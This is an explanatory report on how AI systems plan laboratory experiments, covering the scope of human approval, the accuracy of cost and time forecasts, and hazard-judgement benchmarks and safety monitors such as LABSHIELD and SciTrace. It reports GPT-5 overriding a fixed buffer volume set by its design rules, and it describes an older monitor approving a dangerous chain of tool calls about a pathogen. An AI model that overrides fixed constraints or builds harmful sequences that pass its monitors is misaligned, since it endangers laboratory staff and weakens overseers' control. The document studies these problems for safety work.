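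The software check used a validation schema, a set of machine-readable rules for the plate layout, the controls, the number of copies of each mixture, the available ingredients and the permitted volumes. Some designs failed, so GPT-5 generated twice as many as the team needed. GPT-5 decided what went into the wells, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots.

The reasons for this design were mostly practical and had little to do with danger. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that the validation prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but cannot be carried out by a robot. Smith and colleagues add that they wanted the model to explore biology, not debug robot code.

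People still made decisions between rounds. GPT-5 suggested so many new ingredients that the team asked it to rank them, then bought the commercially available ones and added them to the permitted list. The team also changed some stock solutions and improved the cell extract. In effect, they approved a range of possible experiments and let the model choose within it.

In the first three rounds, a second language model acting as principal investigator scored the designs. The team used no scores in the next two rounds, and in the final round the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by human experts. Some of the best mixtures from the early rounds came from high-scoring designs and others from low-scoring ones, and costs also fell in the rounds without scoring. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that the automated reviewer helped.

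The project tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, and the best one made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record. Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in two of the 480 plates from the six main rounds, both after the robots had run them. On one plate, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the team added a rule to prevent this. On the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells, and no protein formed.

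A biologist who glanced at the glucose-and-ribose plate would probably have stopped it. But at five minutes a plate, reviewing all 480 would have taken 40 hours to save two plates. That would be a poor use of a biologist's time when a mistake wastes a plate of reagents, though it could be worthwhile if a mistake might injure someone. The count of two excludes any designs that were valid but scientifically pointless.

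Scientific American reports that GPT-5 once specified a negative volume of water while trying to fit in new ingredients. Technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume. This may be the plate with the buffer problem, which also ended up with too much liquid. If so, the two accounts differ on whether anyone noticed before the run.

### Many small decisions or one large one

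Narrow approvals lead to many requests. If the Toronto researcher had needed to approve each injection, the campaign would have produced 20 requests, and the instrument could have stood idle until someone answered each one. PACE-SIMS would have needed a decision every 11 to 17 minutes, which is close to the constant attendance it was meant to replace. People who get too many requests may also stop reading them carefully.

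More approval requests do not guarantee a better view of the plan, either. Every step was valid in the EOS plan that skipped fetching a beaker. To catch the omission, a reviewer who saw the steps one at a time would have had to remember that fetching the beaker should have come earlier.

A reviewer who gives broad approval is judging actions that nobody has chosen yet. With 28 wells, 20 injections and repeats allowed, there are 28²⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²⁹. No one can review them all, but it may be enough to consider the worst one. In Toronto, every permitted sequence used samples people had already prepared and a method they had approved. At 15 minutes an injection, the worst case was roughly five hours of wasted instrument time, which a researcher can reasonably accept in advance.

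The same reasoning applies to the protein project, where the worst permitted plate wasted some reagents. In PACE-SIMS the worst case could have been much worse, since an agent that kept repeating bad measurements would use up the sample. The plan limited this risk by reserving particular spare spots and allowing only one repeat before the agent had to call for help. If an agent can choose its own reagents from a large chemical store, the worst case may be an explosion, and a reviewer may not be able to rule that out from a list of permitted chemicals.

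Limits on the worst case do not make a useful result likely. A random choice of 20 different wells from the Toronto plate would stay within every limit but miss the best well 29% of the time. The researcher was relying on the agent to choose better than chance.

Choosing one of SCP's ranked plans falls between these extremes, because the scientist approves a whole plan whose steps already exist. The table compares the five systems in this section.

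| System | What the reviewer sees | What one approval covers | What software enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOS agent | Plan as a diagram, and requests to change something | One tool call, which may start a 30-experiment campaign | Valid plan structure, parameter ranges, approval before changes |
| Osprey at the Advanced Light Source | Full plan with dependencies, and generated code | A plan, a script or a machine-control step | Operating boundaries, restricted access for generated code |
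| PACE-SIMS | Measurement plan, then safety limits, settings and sequence | One run, including four possible responses to each result | Safety limits, permitted commands |
| Toronto agent | Wells, objective, method and injection budget | Up to 20 injections in any order (later 30) | Wells, method, budget, access to the instrument |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Ingredients and design rules, with no review of single plates | Any plate that satisfies the rules | Layout, controls, copies, ingredients, volumes |

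## How accurate are the time and cost estimates?

The time and cost on a plan card can be too low even when every figure behind them is right on average. Two of the errors come from arithmetic alone and affect human planners as much as AI systems. In real laboratories, failed steps, repeats and late deliveries add further time and cost. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of forecast and actual cost or time for AI-planned laboratory runs. The best evidence comes from experiments planned by people and from AI agents' forecasts of their own work on computers.

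### Waiting for the slowest step

Suppose an assay needs three preparations, which run at the same time on separate equipment. Each takes 4 hours with probability 0.8, and 12 hours with probability 0.2 because something goes wrong and it has to be restarted. The average time for each preparation is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 hours. A planner that uses this average will forecast that the assay can start after 5.6 hours.

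The assay has to wait for the slowest preparation, however. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them take 4 hours is 0.8³, or 0.512. Otherwise the assay starts after 12 hours. The average start time is therefore

0.512 × 4 + 0.488 × 12 ≈ 7.9 hours

The forecast is 2.3 hours too short, although the figure for each preparation was correct, because a preparation that finishes early cannot make up for one that finishes late. The error grows as more preparations run in parallel. With ten, the average start is after 11.1 hours. If one person did the three preparations in sequence, the averages would add up to 16.8 hours, and the forecast would be right on average.

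Even the correct average of 7.9 hours is a poor guide to any one run, because the assay starts after either 4 or 12 hours, with nearly equal probability. The difference matters to anyone who has booked the instrument for the afternoon.

The result also depends on whether the delays have a common cause. If the only delays come from a freezer failure that holds up all three preparations at once, the average start is back to 5.6 hours. A planner can handle both shared and separate delays by simulating the whole task graph many times, drawing each duration from past runs, but this requires data on how much the durations vary and which delays tend to occur together. The instrument cards that Zhu and colleagues proposed lack this data because they give only one estimated duration per operation.

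### The cheapest-looking plan

The other arithmetic error comes from choosing among plans. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for business decisions, but it applies to any process that ranks options by uncertain estimates.

Suppose a planner proposes three candidate plans, each with a true cost of $10,000. Its estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $2,000, so about two-thirds of them fall within $2,000 of the true cost. The planner ranks the plans from lowest to highest estimated cost. Because the true costs are equal, the errors alone determine which plan ranks first. The lowest of three such estimates is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations below the true cost, so the top-ranked plan shows an average cost of about $8,300 and overruns it by about $1,700.

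The laboratory would have paid $10,000 whichever plan it chose, so the ranking did no harm in this case. But the low estimate harmed the budget and any decision that depended on the experiment costing less than $9,000.

The error grows with the number of candidates. Lukeprog's online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation for 30 equally good options, in which choosing the one that looks best leads to a disappointment of about two standard deviations. In the example above, a $10,000 plan would appear to cost about $6,000. This is a particular concern with AI planners because they can easily draft more plans. A reviewer who sees the top three plans usually can't tell whether the planner picked them from five or five hundred.

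The average overrun is smaller when the plans' true costs differ. If the three plans would cost $8,000, $10,000 and $12,000, it falls to about $1,100, and the planner picks the cheapest one 73% of the time. These figures follow from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. A mistake in their original simulation had understated the overrun in this case by more than half.

### Correcting the estimate

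Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner knew before making it. When costs and errors are both normally distributed, this has a simple form:

corrected estimate = m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here V is the original estimate and m is the average actual cost of similar past work. τ is the standard deviation of the true costs of such work, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates. The correction moves each estimate towards the past average, giving less weight to noisier estimates. In the example with three identical plans, τ is zero, so w is zero and every corrected estimate is $10,000, which is right. If the true costs also had a standard deviation of $2,000, w would be one half and an estimate of $8,300 would become $9,150.

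If every plan has the same σ and the same past average, the correction changes the budget but not the ranking. The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose similar work costs $10,000 on average and τ is $1,500. A plan using an unfamiliar method is estimated at $8,300 with a σ of $3,000, and a routine plan is estimated at $8,800 with a σ of $500. The correction raises the estimate for the unfamiliar plan to $9,660 and the estimate for the routine plan to $8,920, so the routine plan becomes the cheaper one.

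To do this, a laboratory needs the actual costs of a reasonable number of similar runs, which give m and τ. It also needs the estimates it made before those runs, because σ comes from comparing them with the actual costs. Many laboratories could probably recover the actual costs from invoices and instrument logs, but the old estimates are easier to lose unless someone saves them with the plan.

One reader of lukeprog's essay objected that the corrected figure still rests on earlier estimates and could hide old mistakes. This is a fair worry when the past work is not very similar to the new work. The correction works best for organisations that repeat the same kind of decision many times, and a laboratory trying a technique for the first time has no such record. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a correction of this type at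 Meta, which chooses winners from large numbers of online experiments. It reduced bias more than existing methods, even when the data substantially violated its assumptions.

### What replicating cancer research cost

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) gives the average cost per paper at four stages, and published records of how a laboratory budget changes are rare.

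| Stage | Average cost per paper | Final cost compared with this figure |
|---|---|---|
| Initial budget | $25,000 | 110% higher |
| Start of peer review of the protocols | $35,750 | 47% higher |
| Start of data collection | $42,017 | 25% higher |
| Completion | $52,574 | – |

The estimate a person sees when approving a plan is most like the project's estimate at the start of data collection. By then, outside experts had reviewed the protocols, and commercial or university laboratories had reviewed the work they would do. The studies still cost 25% more than expected on average. The comparison is imperfect because the project dropped papers along the way, so the averages may not cover the same studies. The final figure also leaves out the project's own staff, donated reagents and discounts.

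Errington and colleagues give a final cost of about $53,000 per experiment in their discussion, but this seems to be the cost per study. The 29 studies cost $1,524,640 in total, or about $30,500 for each of the 50 completed experiments.

Laboratories finished 50 of the 76 experiments they started. Fifty out of 193 is not the success rate of laboratory work, because the project dropped 83 experiments after exchanges with the original authors, before any work on them began, and stopped some viable experiments so that it could afford to finish others.

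Although the plans had passed peer review, 51 of those 76 needed changes to the protocol, ranging from a different antibody concentration to a new source of tumour cells. The laboratories managed to make all the necessary changes in 21 of the 51.

In one study, researchers injected mice with tumour cells engineered to glow so that they could follow the disease and start treatment at the right moment. The mice became ill, but the cells did not glow detectably. The team had to select brighter cells, run a pilot study to find the right timing, and then repeat the experiment. Another study required at least 80% of the cells to express a particular gene before the mouse experiment could begin. After several attempts with new cells and new DNA, the laboratory was still short of 80%, and the researchers gave up because of the rising cost. An accurate list of materials and prices for either study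 could still have left out most of the overrun.

Relying on other organisations also caused delays. One group of authors agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that the experiment needed. More than a year later, the two institutions still had not finalised the legal agreement to transfer it, and the project team remade the plasmid from scratch.

A study took 197 weeks on average from the selection of a paper to the acceptance of the results. The experiments took an average of 90 of those weeks, and the middle half of studies spent between 44 and 127 weeks on them. Preparing to start took a median of three weeks but a mean of 12, because a few studies took far longer than the rest. A three-week forecast would have been long enough for about half the studies but far too short for those few. Errington and colleagues say that the project took longer than they had estimated, but they do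 not give the original forecast for each phase, so the size of the time overrun is unknown.

Experiments on mice and tumours are slow and variable, and a robot filling a plate with known chemicals should be more predictable. The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to most AI-planned runs. The cause of the overruns is more relevant, because cells can also behave unexpectedly when a robot runs a flawless protocol.

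### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their plans will take and what they will cost, even when they know that similar plans have overrun. This tendency is called the planning fallacy. In 1979, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky traced it to a habit of focusing on the details of the case at hand and neglecting how similar cases turned out.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts Kahneman's experience on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. Despite knowing this, the expert had just given a much shorter estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

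Buehler, Griffin and Ross found in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) that people underestimate how long they will take to finish tasks, but not how long others will take. This suggests that a reviewer who did not write a plan may judge its duration better than its author, as long as the reviewer doesn't start from the author's estimate.

Flyvbjerg recommends forecasting from past cases. The forecaster first picks a class of similar completed projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, then finds the distribution of actual outcomes in that class. Finally, the forecaster places the new project in the distribution, which in practice means moving the best guess towards the class average and widening the range around it. This is close to the correction for the optimizer's curse, although Flyvbjerg derives it from psychology.

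For a laboratory, the reference class might be the last 40 times it ran a particular assay. If 10 of those runs needed a repeat, a plan that budgets for one attempt is probably optimistic, and the laboratory can see this without predicting which step will fail. The method is less useful for a new technique, where the laboratory has to choose between a few close precedents and many loose ones. It also cannot predict an outcome worse than anything in the record.

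Flyvbjerg's data come from large transport projects, where costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical errors would average out near zero, and so blames optimism and deliberate understatement by people who want their project approved. The optimizer's curse weakens this argument, because if governments tend to build the projects with the most favourable estimates, those projects will overrun on average even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. An average overrun therefore doesn't prove optimism or understatement, though they may still explain most of it.

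### Can AI systems forecast their own work?

An AI planner's forecasts can be inaccurate even though it has no career to protect and no reason to feel optimistic. The best measurements test how well agents predict their own token use. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which providers charge for language models. The price per token is public, so the uncertainty is almost entirely about how many the agent will use.

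Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested eight models on 500 software-repair tasks. Before attempting a task, each agent could inspect the code and run preliminary commands, and then had to estimate how many tokens it would need. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. All eight models systematically underestimated their token use. Two of the older models spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task itself.

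Some of this error would be hard for any forecaster to avoid. When the same agent repeated the same task four times, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. A person could not easily correct the forecast by judging how hard the task looks, because experts' ratings of how long a human programmer would need were only weakly related to the number of tokens the agents used.

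A forecaster can allow for this variation by giving a range. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked agents for ranges that should contain the actual total 90% of the time. The ranges that agents gave before starting the task contained it only 52.7% of the time. A statistical model that the researchers trained on records of past runs reached 82.0%, mainly because its ranges were more than twice as wide.

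Once the agent had completed some steps, the trained model's error in forecasting the remaining tokens was on average 28% smaller than that of the best alternative, but before the run started its error was 2% larger. The person approving a plan needs the forecast before the run starts, when past records helped least with the central estimate, though they still gave a range that better reflected the uncertainty.

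Past records also helped only if they resembled the new work. On an unfamiliar type of task, the trained model's mid-run errors were 47% larger than those of the agents' own forecasts. With data from 20 tasks of the new type, the model's errors were 15% smaller than the forecasts' errors. Collecting 20 runs is much easier for a laboratory that repeats one assay every week than for one that changes its methods with every project.

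Models have also predicted time badly, though in a different direction. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text. The median estimate was about six times the actual time for GPT-5 and nearly four times for GPT-4o. The two smaller models tended to guess too low, and their guesses were not significantly related to the actual times. On six longer tasks that involved using software tools, estimates were wrong by a factor of five to ten.

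Garikaparthi's explanation is that models are trained on a lot of text about how long tasks take people, but cannot observe their own speed, which depends on hardware and network delays. When asked which of two tasks would take it longer, GPT-5 was right on only 2 of 11 pairs in which the harder-looking task was quicker.

In Bai's and Garikaparthi's studies, which both included GPT-5, the model underestimated the tokens it would use on software repairs and overestimated the time it would take on short tasks. No single correction, such as doubling every estimate, would fix both errors. Stronger models have since appeared and may forecast better, but they still cannot determine how busy a server or a centrifuge will be without data from another program.

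An agent's cost can also depend on billing details. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) includes a log of one agent-run search for porous crystals, done entirely on computers. The session took 80 minutes and cost $11.44 in model fees, while the scientific calculations on 80 candidates took less than five minutes. The input cost $9.60, but would have cost $57.80 without the provider's discount on text the model had already processed. A forecast with the exact token count could therefore be wrong by a factor of six on input, the largest part of the bill. In a physical laboratory, fees of this size would usually be small compared with the cost of materials and instrument time.

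These studies provide little evidence about a planner that gets its times from a scheduler and its costs from a price list. They are more relevant when a language model fills the gaps, for instance by guessing how long an unfamiliar purification will take. A laboratory version of Bai's experiment would compare an AI planner's forecast for each run with the actual time and cost. Even new projects may not do this. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) describes a self-driving laboratory for 3D-printed metals that is still being built. Hur and Lee plan to measure how long it takes to reach a target and how many successes it achieves for its spending on measurements. Those results would show whether the laboratory is fast and cheap, but not whether it can predict its own time and costs.

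### What a laboratory can know before a run

A laboratory can know list prices, fixed fees and the instrument times set by the protocol almost exactly. Outside laboratories can also quote a price for the work, and in the cancer project these quotes took a median of two days to arrive.

The time and cost estimates on a plan card assume that everything works the first time. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the laboratory repeats it until it succeeds, the average number of attempts is 1/p. In the invented enzyme assay from earlier, an experienced chemist gave Plans A, B and C a 50%, 75% and 90% chance of a usable answer, so they would take an average of about 2, 1.3 and 1.1 attempts.

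| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on the card | $108 | $234 | $342 |
| Average cost per usable answer | $216 | $312 | $380 |
| Latency on the card | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Average time per usable answer | 6 hours | 4.7 hours | 7.2 hours |

Plan A is still the cheapest, but by much less, and Plan B is now the fastest. The calculation assumes that the laboratory has plenty of enzyme and that each attempt is independent of the last. If Plan A failed because it used the wrong amount of enzyme, repeating it would fail again, and it would cost even more than calculated. The prices and times on the card are easy to look up, but laboratories are least likely to have data on the chance of success, which changes the order of the plans.

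Repeats can add significant time even to a well-planned campaign. Five repeats of about 14 minutes each added more than an hour to Ievlev and colleagues' ion-beam run, which would otherwise have taken about seven hours. The plan permitted repeats, so the researcher could have known the longest possible run time in advance, but not how many repeats this run would need.

Queue times can change whenever another group submits samples, and how long a repair takes depends as much on who is available as on what broke. Clearing a jammed rack may take two minutes in the afternoon, but if the rack jams at midnight and nobody can fix it remotely, the run can be delayed until morning.

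## How well can AI systems judge what might go wrong?

An "experimental risk" field on a plan card can merge two questions that need different evidence: whether the procedure could hurt someone or damage equipment, and whether the experiment will fail to give a usable answer. In the GPT-5 protein project, the plate that contained only glucose and ribose was useless but harmless. The Texas Tech student successfully made the nickel compound that exploded. One mistake can also cause both kinds of harm. King points out that an incorrect command to a physical laboratory may damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

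A laboratory that runs an assay every day can check forecasts of failure against its results within weeks. It has far too few accidents to check forecasts of danger that way, so researchers usually test hazard judgement by comparing an AI system's answers with those of experts or another AI system.

### Spotting hazards in a laboratory

LabSafety Bench is an early test of how well AI models identify hazards, assess risks and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. It includes 765 multiple-choice questions aligned with US workplace safety rules. A model answering these questions only has to recognise the right answer among the options, while a model planning an experiment has to think of the hazards itself.

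*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with 164 tasks for a robot working at a bench, a fume hood or a sink. The model sees each scene through cameras on the robot's head, torso and wrists. It answers multiple-choice questions, then names whatever is unsafe, such as an open solvent bottle beside a hotplate, and the kind of accident that could follow. It also rates the danger on a four-step scale and writes a plan. In the most dangerous scenes, the correct plan is to refuse the task. People with relevant training took the same test.

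| Measure (%) | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 92.0 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| Overall safety score on open questions | 87.3 | 53.7 | 52.6 |
| Experts' unsafe factors that the answer included | 84.8 | 70.4 | 67.5 |
| Unsafe factors in the answer that experts also listed | 89.6 | 41.8 | 44.3 |
| Experts' accident types that the answer included | 89.6 | 60.8 | 52.2 |
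| Higher-risk scenes rated too low | 5.5 | 32.9 | 22.9 |

GPT-5.2 had the best overall safety score of the 25 models in the main results, but it was still 34 points behind people. That gap exaggerates how many hazards the model missed, because the overall score averages ten measures, several of which penalise a model for naming hazards that the experts did not list. GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors on the experts' lists, compared with 85% for people, but more than half of the factors it named were not on those lists. Some of the extra factors may have been real hazards that the experts left out. The rest would take up a reviewer's time, which is usually a smaller problem than an omitted hazard.

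The last row of the table shows how often each model underrated scenes in the top two danger levels, where the robot should at least stop and alert someone. This row matters more for a plan card because a reviewer who sees a reassuring rating may have no other reason to look closely at the plan. GPT-5.2 underrated a third of these scenes. Gemini 3 Pro did best but still underrated nearly a quarter, and one model underrated all of them.

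GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered 73.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their safety scores on the open questions were 41.7 and 51.2. In a separate experiment, the same two models performed substantially worse when Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the prompt. A planner's risk rating may therefore depend on instructions that the reviewer never sees.

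The exact scores warrant caution because GPT-5.2 generated many of the candidate tasks, which may have given it an advantage. Another language model, GPT-4o, also graded some of the answers and seems to have been lenient. It gave GPT-5.2's plans an average of 86.6 out of 100, almost the same as the 88.4 it gave people's plans. But only 50% of GPT-5.2's plans agreed with the experts' plans, compared with 85% of people's. A plan can differ from the experts' and still be safe, so agreement with the experts may be too strict a measure. Even so, the difference is a concern for a laboratory that uses one model to approve another model's plans.

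Human annotators wrote the reference answers, so the human score partly measures how much trained people agree with each other. It doesn't show that they would have predicted 87% of real accidents.

Sun and colleagues published these results in March 2026. The Claude models in their main results are from the Claude 4 family, which is older than the Claude Opus 5 that the Toronto group used. Newer models may do considerably better, so the scores are not evidence of a lasting limit.

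A planner may also have less information than the models in this test because it may have no pictures of the laboratory, and a written protocol would not show that someone has left a bottle open. *Chemist Eye* (2026) describes a system that uses an image-interpreting model to look for such problems during the work. On real data from a self-driving laboratory with three mobile robots, its performance reached 88% for spotting possible hazards and 95% for deciding what to do. These figures come from a different test and are not comparable with the LABSHIELD scores, but they suggest that a laboratory could use AI to watch for hazards that nobody could have put on the plan card.

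### When harmless steps are dangerous together

A checker that examines one step at a time can miss a hazard that arises only from a combination of steps. For example, a plan might rinse one tube with bleach and later rinse another with acid. Each rinse is routine, but if both drain into the same waste bottle, they can release chlorine, a toxic gas. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes safety controls for self-driving laboratories, warns that AI systems can write protocols that are correct in form but physically dangerous.

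The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models struggle with long sequences of actions, which makes it harder for them to foresee the later consequences of a step in a chemical synthesis. An agent can also retrieve a wrong fact about a reagent before planning starts, and that error can pass through the synthesis plan into the robot's instructions.

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole sequence of work by an AI system that does research in four stages: developing an idea, running experiments, writing a paper and reviewing it. The stages share a risk record, whereas in an earlier system each stage had its own safety filter and a warning at one stage did not reach the next. At each stage, a language model reads the record and the current task, then assigns one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "block". The overall level is the highest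 that any stage has assigned, and it rises by one more step when certain kinds of risk occur together. Early warnings therefore stay in force, presumably including false alarms.

Before each tool call runs, a second component checks whether the original request is harmful, whether the call is safe on its own, and whether it would complete a dangerous sequence after all the previous calls. It can allow, modify or block the call. In one example, an agent looked up a pathogen's genome, searched for antibiotic-resistance genes and asked for a protein-structure prediction. The older monitor approved all three calls. SciTrace blocked the third and suggested a harmless organism instead.

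Swaminathan and colleagues found 80 tasks in which the older monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the full sequence unsafe. SciTrace detected the danger in 63 of them, or 79%. The rate was 83% in biology and 81% in chemistry, but 64% in information science, where the danger often comes from combining private data.

Most of the improvement in tool safety came from the sequence checker. With the older system, 78.1% of tool calls were safe. Adding only the shared risk record raised this to 79.2%, adding only the sequence checker raised it to 89.7%, and adding both raised it to 92.5%. The shared record contributed more to refusing harmful requests, and the two worked better together than either did alone.

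It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a physical laboratory, because Swaminathan and colleagues did not test SciTrace in an autonomous wet laboratory and many of the tasks involved deliberate misuse rather than accidents. The tasks also came from a benchmark of risky requests, so the results are weak evidence of how often SciTrace would interrupt ordinary research. GPT-4o's safety judgements were only a rough substitute for people's. In an informal check on 60 tasks, the two correlated at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry and 0.62 in materials science and physics.

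SciTrace uses the same language model to plan experiments and to check the plans. If the model lacks the information that two chemicals react violently, it may miss the danger in both steps. The four models tested date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at chemistry, but any gap in their knowledge could still affect both the plan and the check. The checks made each run 37% to 44% longer, which is a small delay for a laboratory whose reactions take all night.

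A separate safety agent could do the checking. Liu and colleagues suggest adding one called El Agente Seguro to their system, but the Toronto campaign ran without it, so it provides no evidence of how well the combination would work.

Developers can also try to train planners to write safer plans. *SafeDiscovery–Plans* describes an open dataset for this purpose, whose first version is meant to contain about 30,000 records. Each record pairs a research goal and a laboratory setting with a validated plan that reaches the goal or, if the safety rules make that impossible, proposes a safe alternative. Each plan includes protective equipment, engineering controls such as fume hoods, safer substitutes, decision points and citations to authoritative sources. A model could learn from these records which precautions a procedure needs, but it would need other data to learn how often the procedure goes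 wrong when people take those precautions.

### Predicting whether an experiment will work

Published results can make some outcomes easy to predict. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), which uses data from real studies to test how well AI agents choose experiments, checked whether an agent could score well without learning anything from new measurements, and found simple rules that did. One task was to find alloys with the right coercivity, a magnetic material's resistance to losing its magnetisation. Choosing the mixtures closest to half cobalt and half nickel found 39 of the best 60. In a study of biosensors, ranking the later variants by their number of changes scored 0.729, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

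A planner with access to the literature could use similar rules to estimate whether an experiment will work. The biosensor result also shows how a test of such estimates can mislead. The original researchers had used a model to choose the later variants, so the counting rule was partly detecting their selection. The benchmark's designers avoided this by testing agents on variants from the initial library. A planner that predicts published results well may do much worse on experiments that haven't been selected for publication.

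A high chance of success isn't always a reason to prefer a plan. Testing more alloys near a composition that already works is likely to produce another good alloy, but the laboratory may learn less than it would from a riskier experiment on a less similar composition.

Other failures come from the experiment's design, as with the plate whose treated samples were all at the edge. A planner that checks only whether each step is possible would rate such an experiment as very likely to succeed.

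Even a good design can fail when a robot carries it out. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, separately measures whether a robot chooses the right action and whether it completes that action. In one type of task, the robot has to bring the load on a balance to a target. If the target is 200 grams and the balance reads 150, the robot should add 50 grams. If the weight misses the pan, the robot has to try again. A GPT-driven system chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight of them, partly because it dropped weights.

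Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. But if the true rate were 80% and failures were independent, a plan that needed five such operations in a row, with no chance of recovery, would succeed only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A forecast that judged only the robot's choices would have put the chance close to 100%. A planner needs records from the equipment to predict this kind of failure, which also affected PNNL's AutoLabs.

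When a planner does give a chance of success, a reviewer needs the estimates to be calibrated and to separate weak plans from strong ones. Suppose that 80 of a laboratory's last 100 plans worked. A planner that gave every plan an 80% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the reviewer find the weak plans. Another planner might give 80 of those plans a 90% chance, of which 72 worked, and the other 20 a 40% chance, of which 8 worked. It would be equally well calibrated, and the reviewer would know which 20 plans to examine.

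The agents that forecast their own token use were poorly calibrated. That is discouraging, but predicting token use is different from predicting whether an enzyme will stay active. A planner's estimate that an experiment is "90% likely to work" should not carry much weight until someone has checked the planner's forecasts against the results of similar experiments.

### Why danger is harder to check than failure

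Suppose one planner estimates that an assay fails 10% of the time and another estimates 30%. The laboratory runs the assay 20 times and it fails twice. That result is about ten times as likely with a 10% failure rate as with a 30% rate, so a laboratory that had considered the two estimates equally credible should now be about 91% confident in the first.

Now suppose one planner puts the chance of a serious injury at 1 in 1,000 per run and the other puts it at 1 in 100,000. Even 1,000 runs without an injury would be weak evidence about which is right. Such a record would occur 37% of the time if the first estimate were correct and 99% of the time if the second were. Someone who began with equal confidence in both should end up only about 73% confident in the second.

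To rule out a risk of p per run with 95% confidence, a laboratory needs enough accident-free runs that such a record would have only a 5% chance if the risk were really p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

For a risk of 1 in 10,000, this means about 30,000 runs without an accident, which would take more than eight years at ten runs a day. The formula also assumes that every run carries the same risk, but an AI planner may change the procedure each time. Combining the records of many procedures gives an average, which can look low even if one rare procedure is very dangerous.

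If reviewers reject every plan that the planner rates as highly dangerous, the laboratory gets results only from plans that looked safe enough to approve, so it never learns whether the high danger ratings were right. This is a good reason to test those ratings in other ways, but not to run the rejected plans.

A planner can also estimate every hazard on its list correctly and still give a total that is much too low, because the list leaves out a hazard. For example, a reaction might have a 1 in 500 chance of a spill and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a minor burn, for a combined risk of about 0.3%. If it also has a 1 in 100 chance of overheating out of control, which the planner omits, the true total is about 1.3%, more than four times as high. The missing hazard is also the worst of the three. Such omissions are a practical concern. In the LABSHIELD test, GPT-5.2 left out 39% of the accident types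 that experts had listed.

People leave out known hazards too. *Chemical Safety Ecosystem of the American Chemical Society* (2026) quotes Howard Fawcett, an early advocate of chemical safety, on why the society created its Committee on Chemical Safety in 1963. Fully qualified chemists and engineers were suffering serious injuries in accidents that someone "could have predicted" from existing knowledge. The Texas Tech explosion followed this pattern, since the professors already knew that the compound was dangerous. An AI system that reliably recalls known hazards could help prevent such accidents even if it could not estimate their risk accurately.

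Recalling past accidents is less useful when an experiment is new. Visiting scientists at the Molecular Foundry, a research facility in Berkeley, often arrive with plans for reactions that have little precedent in the literature, according to Hatt (2023). A planner that searches accident records for such a reaction may find nothing relevant. That absence can look like a good safety record if the software treats "no reported accidents" the same way for a reaction that nobody has tried as for one that thousands of people have run.

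Vanderbilt University's *Novel Chemicals with Unknown Hazards* (2023) requires researchers to have the necessary training and approval from the lead scientist, the laboratory's designated safety person or both before using a new chemical whose hazards are unknown. The rule doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of an accident. A planning system could similarly mark a hazard as "unknown" and send the plan to someone qualified to assess it.

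## What does a low, medium or high risk label leave out?

A risk label is a coarse category, such as low, medium or high, that replaces estimates of the probability and size of a loss. SCP's "coarse estimates" of experimental risk are presumably of this kind. Even if a planner judges every hazard correctly, reducing its estimates to a label can mislead a reviewer, because the label loses information and can put plans in the wrong order.

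### How the order reverses

Suppose a laboratory calls a probability high if it is at least 10% and a loss large if it is at least $100,000. It labels a plan "low" risk if neither applies, "medium" if one does and "high" if both do. A plan with a 9% chance of losing $90,000 is labeled "low", though its expected loss (probability times loss) is $8,100. A plan with a 12% chance of losing $1,000 is labeled "medium", though its expected loss is only $120. A reviewer who relied on the labels would take more care over the second plan, even though the first has an expected loss more than 60 times as large.

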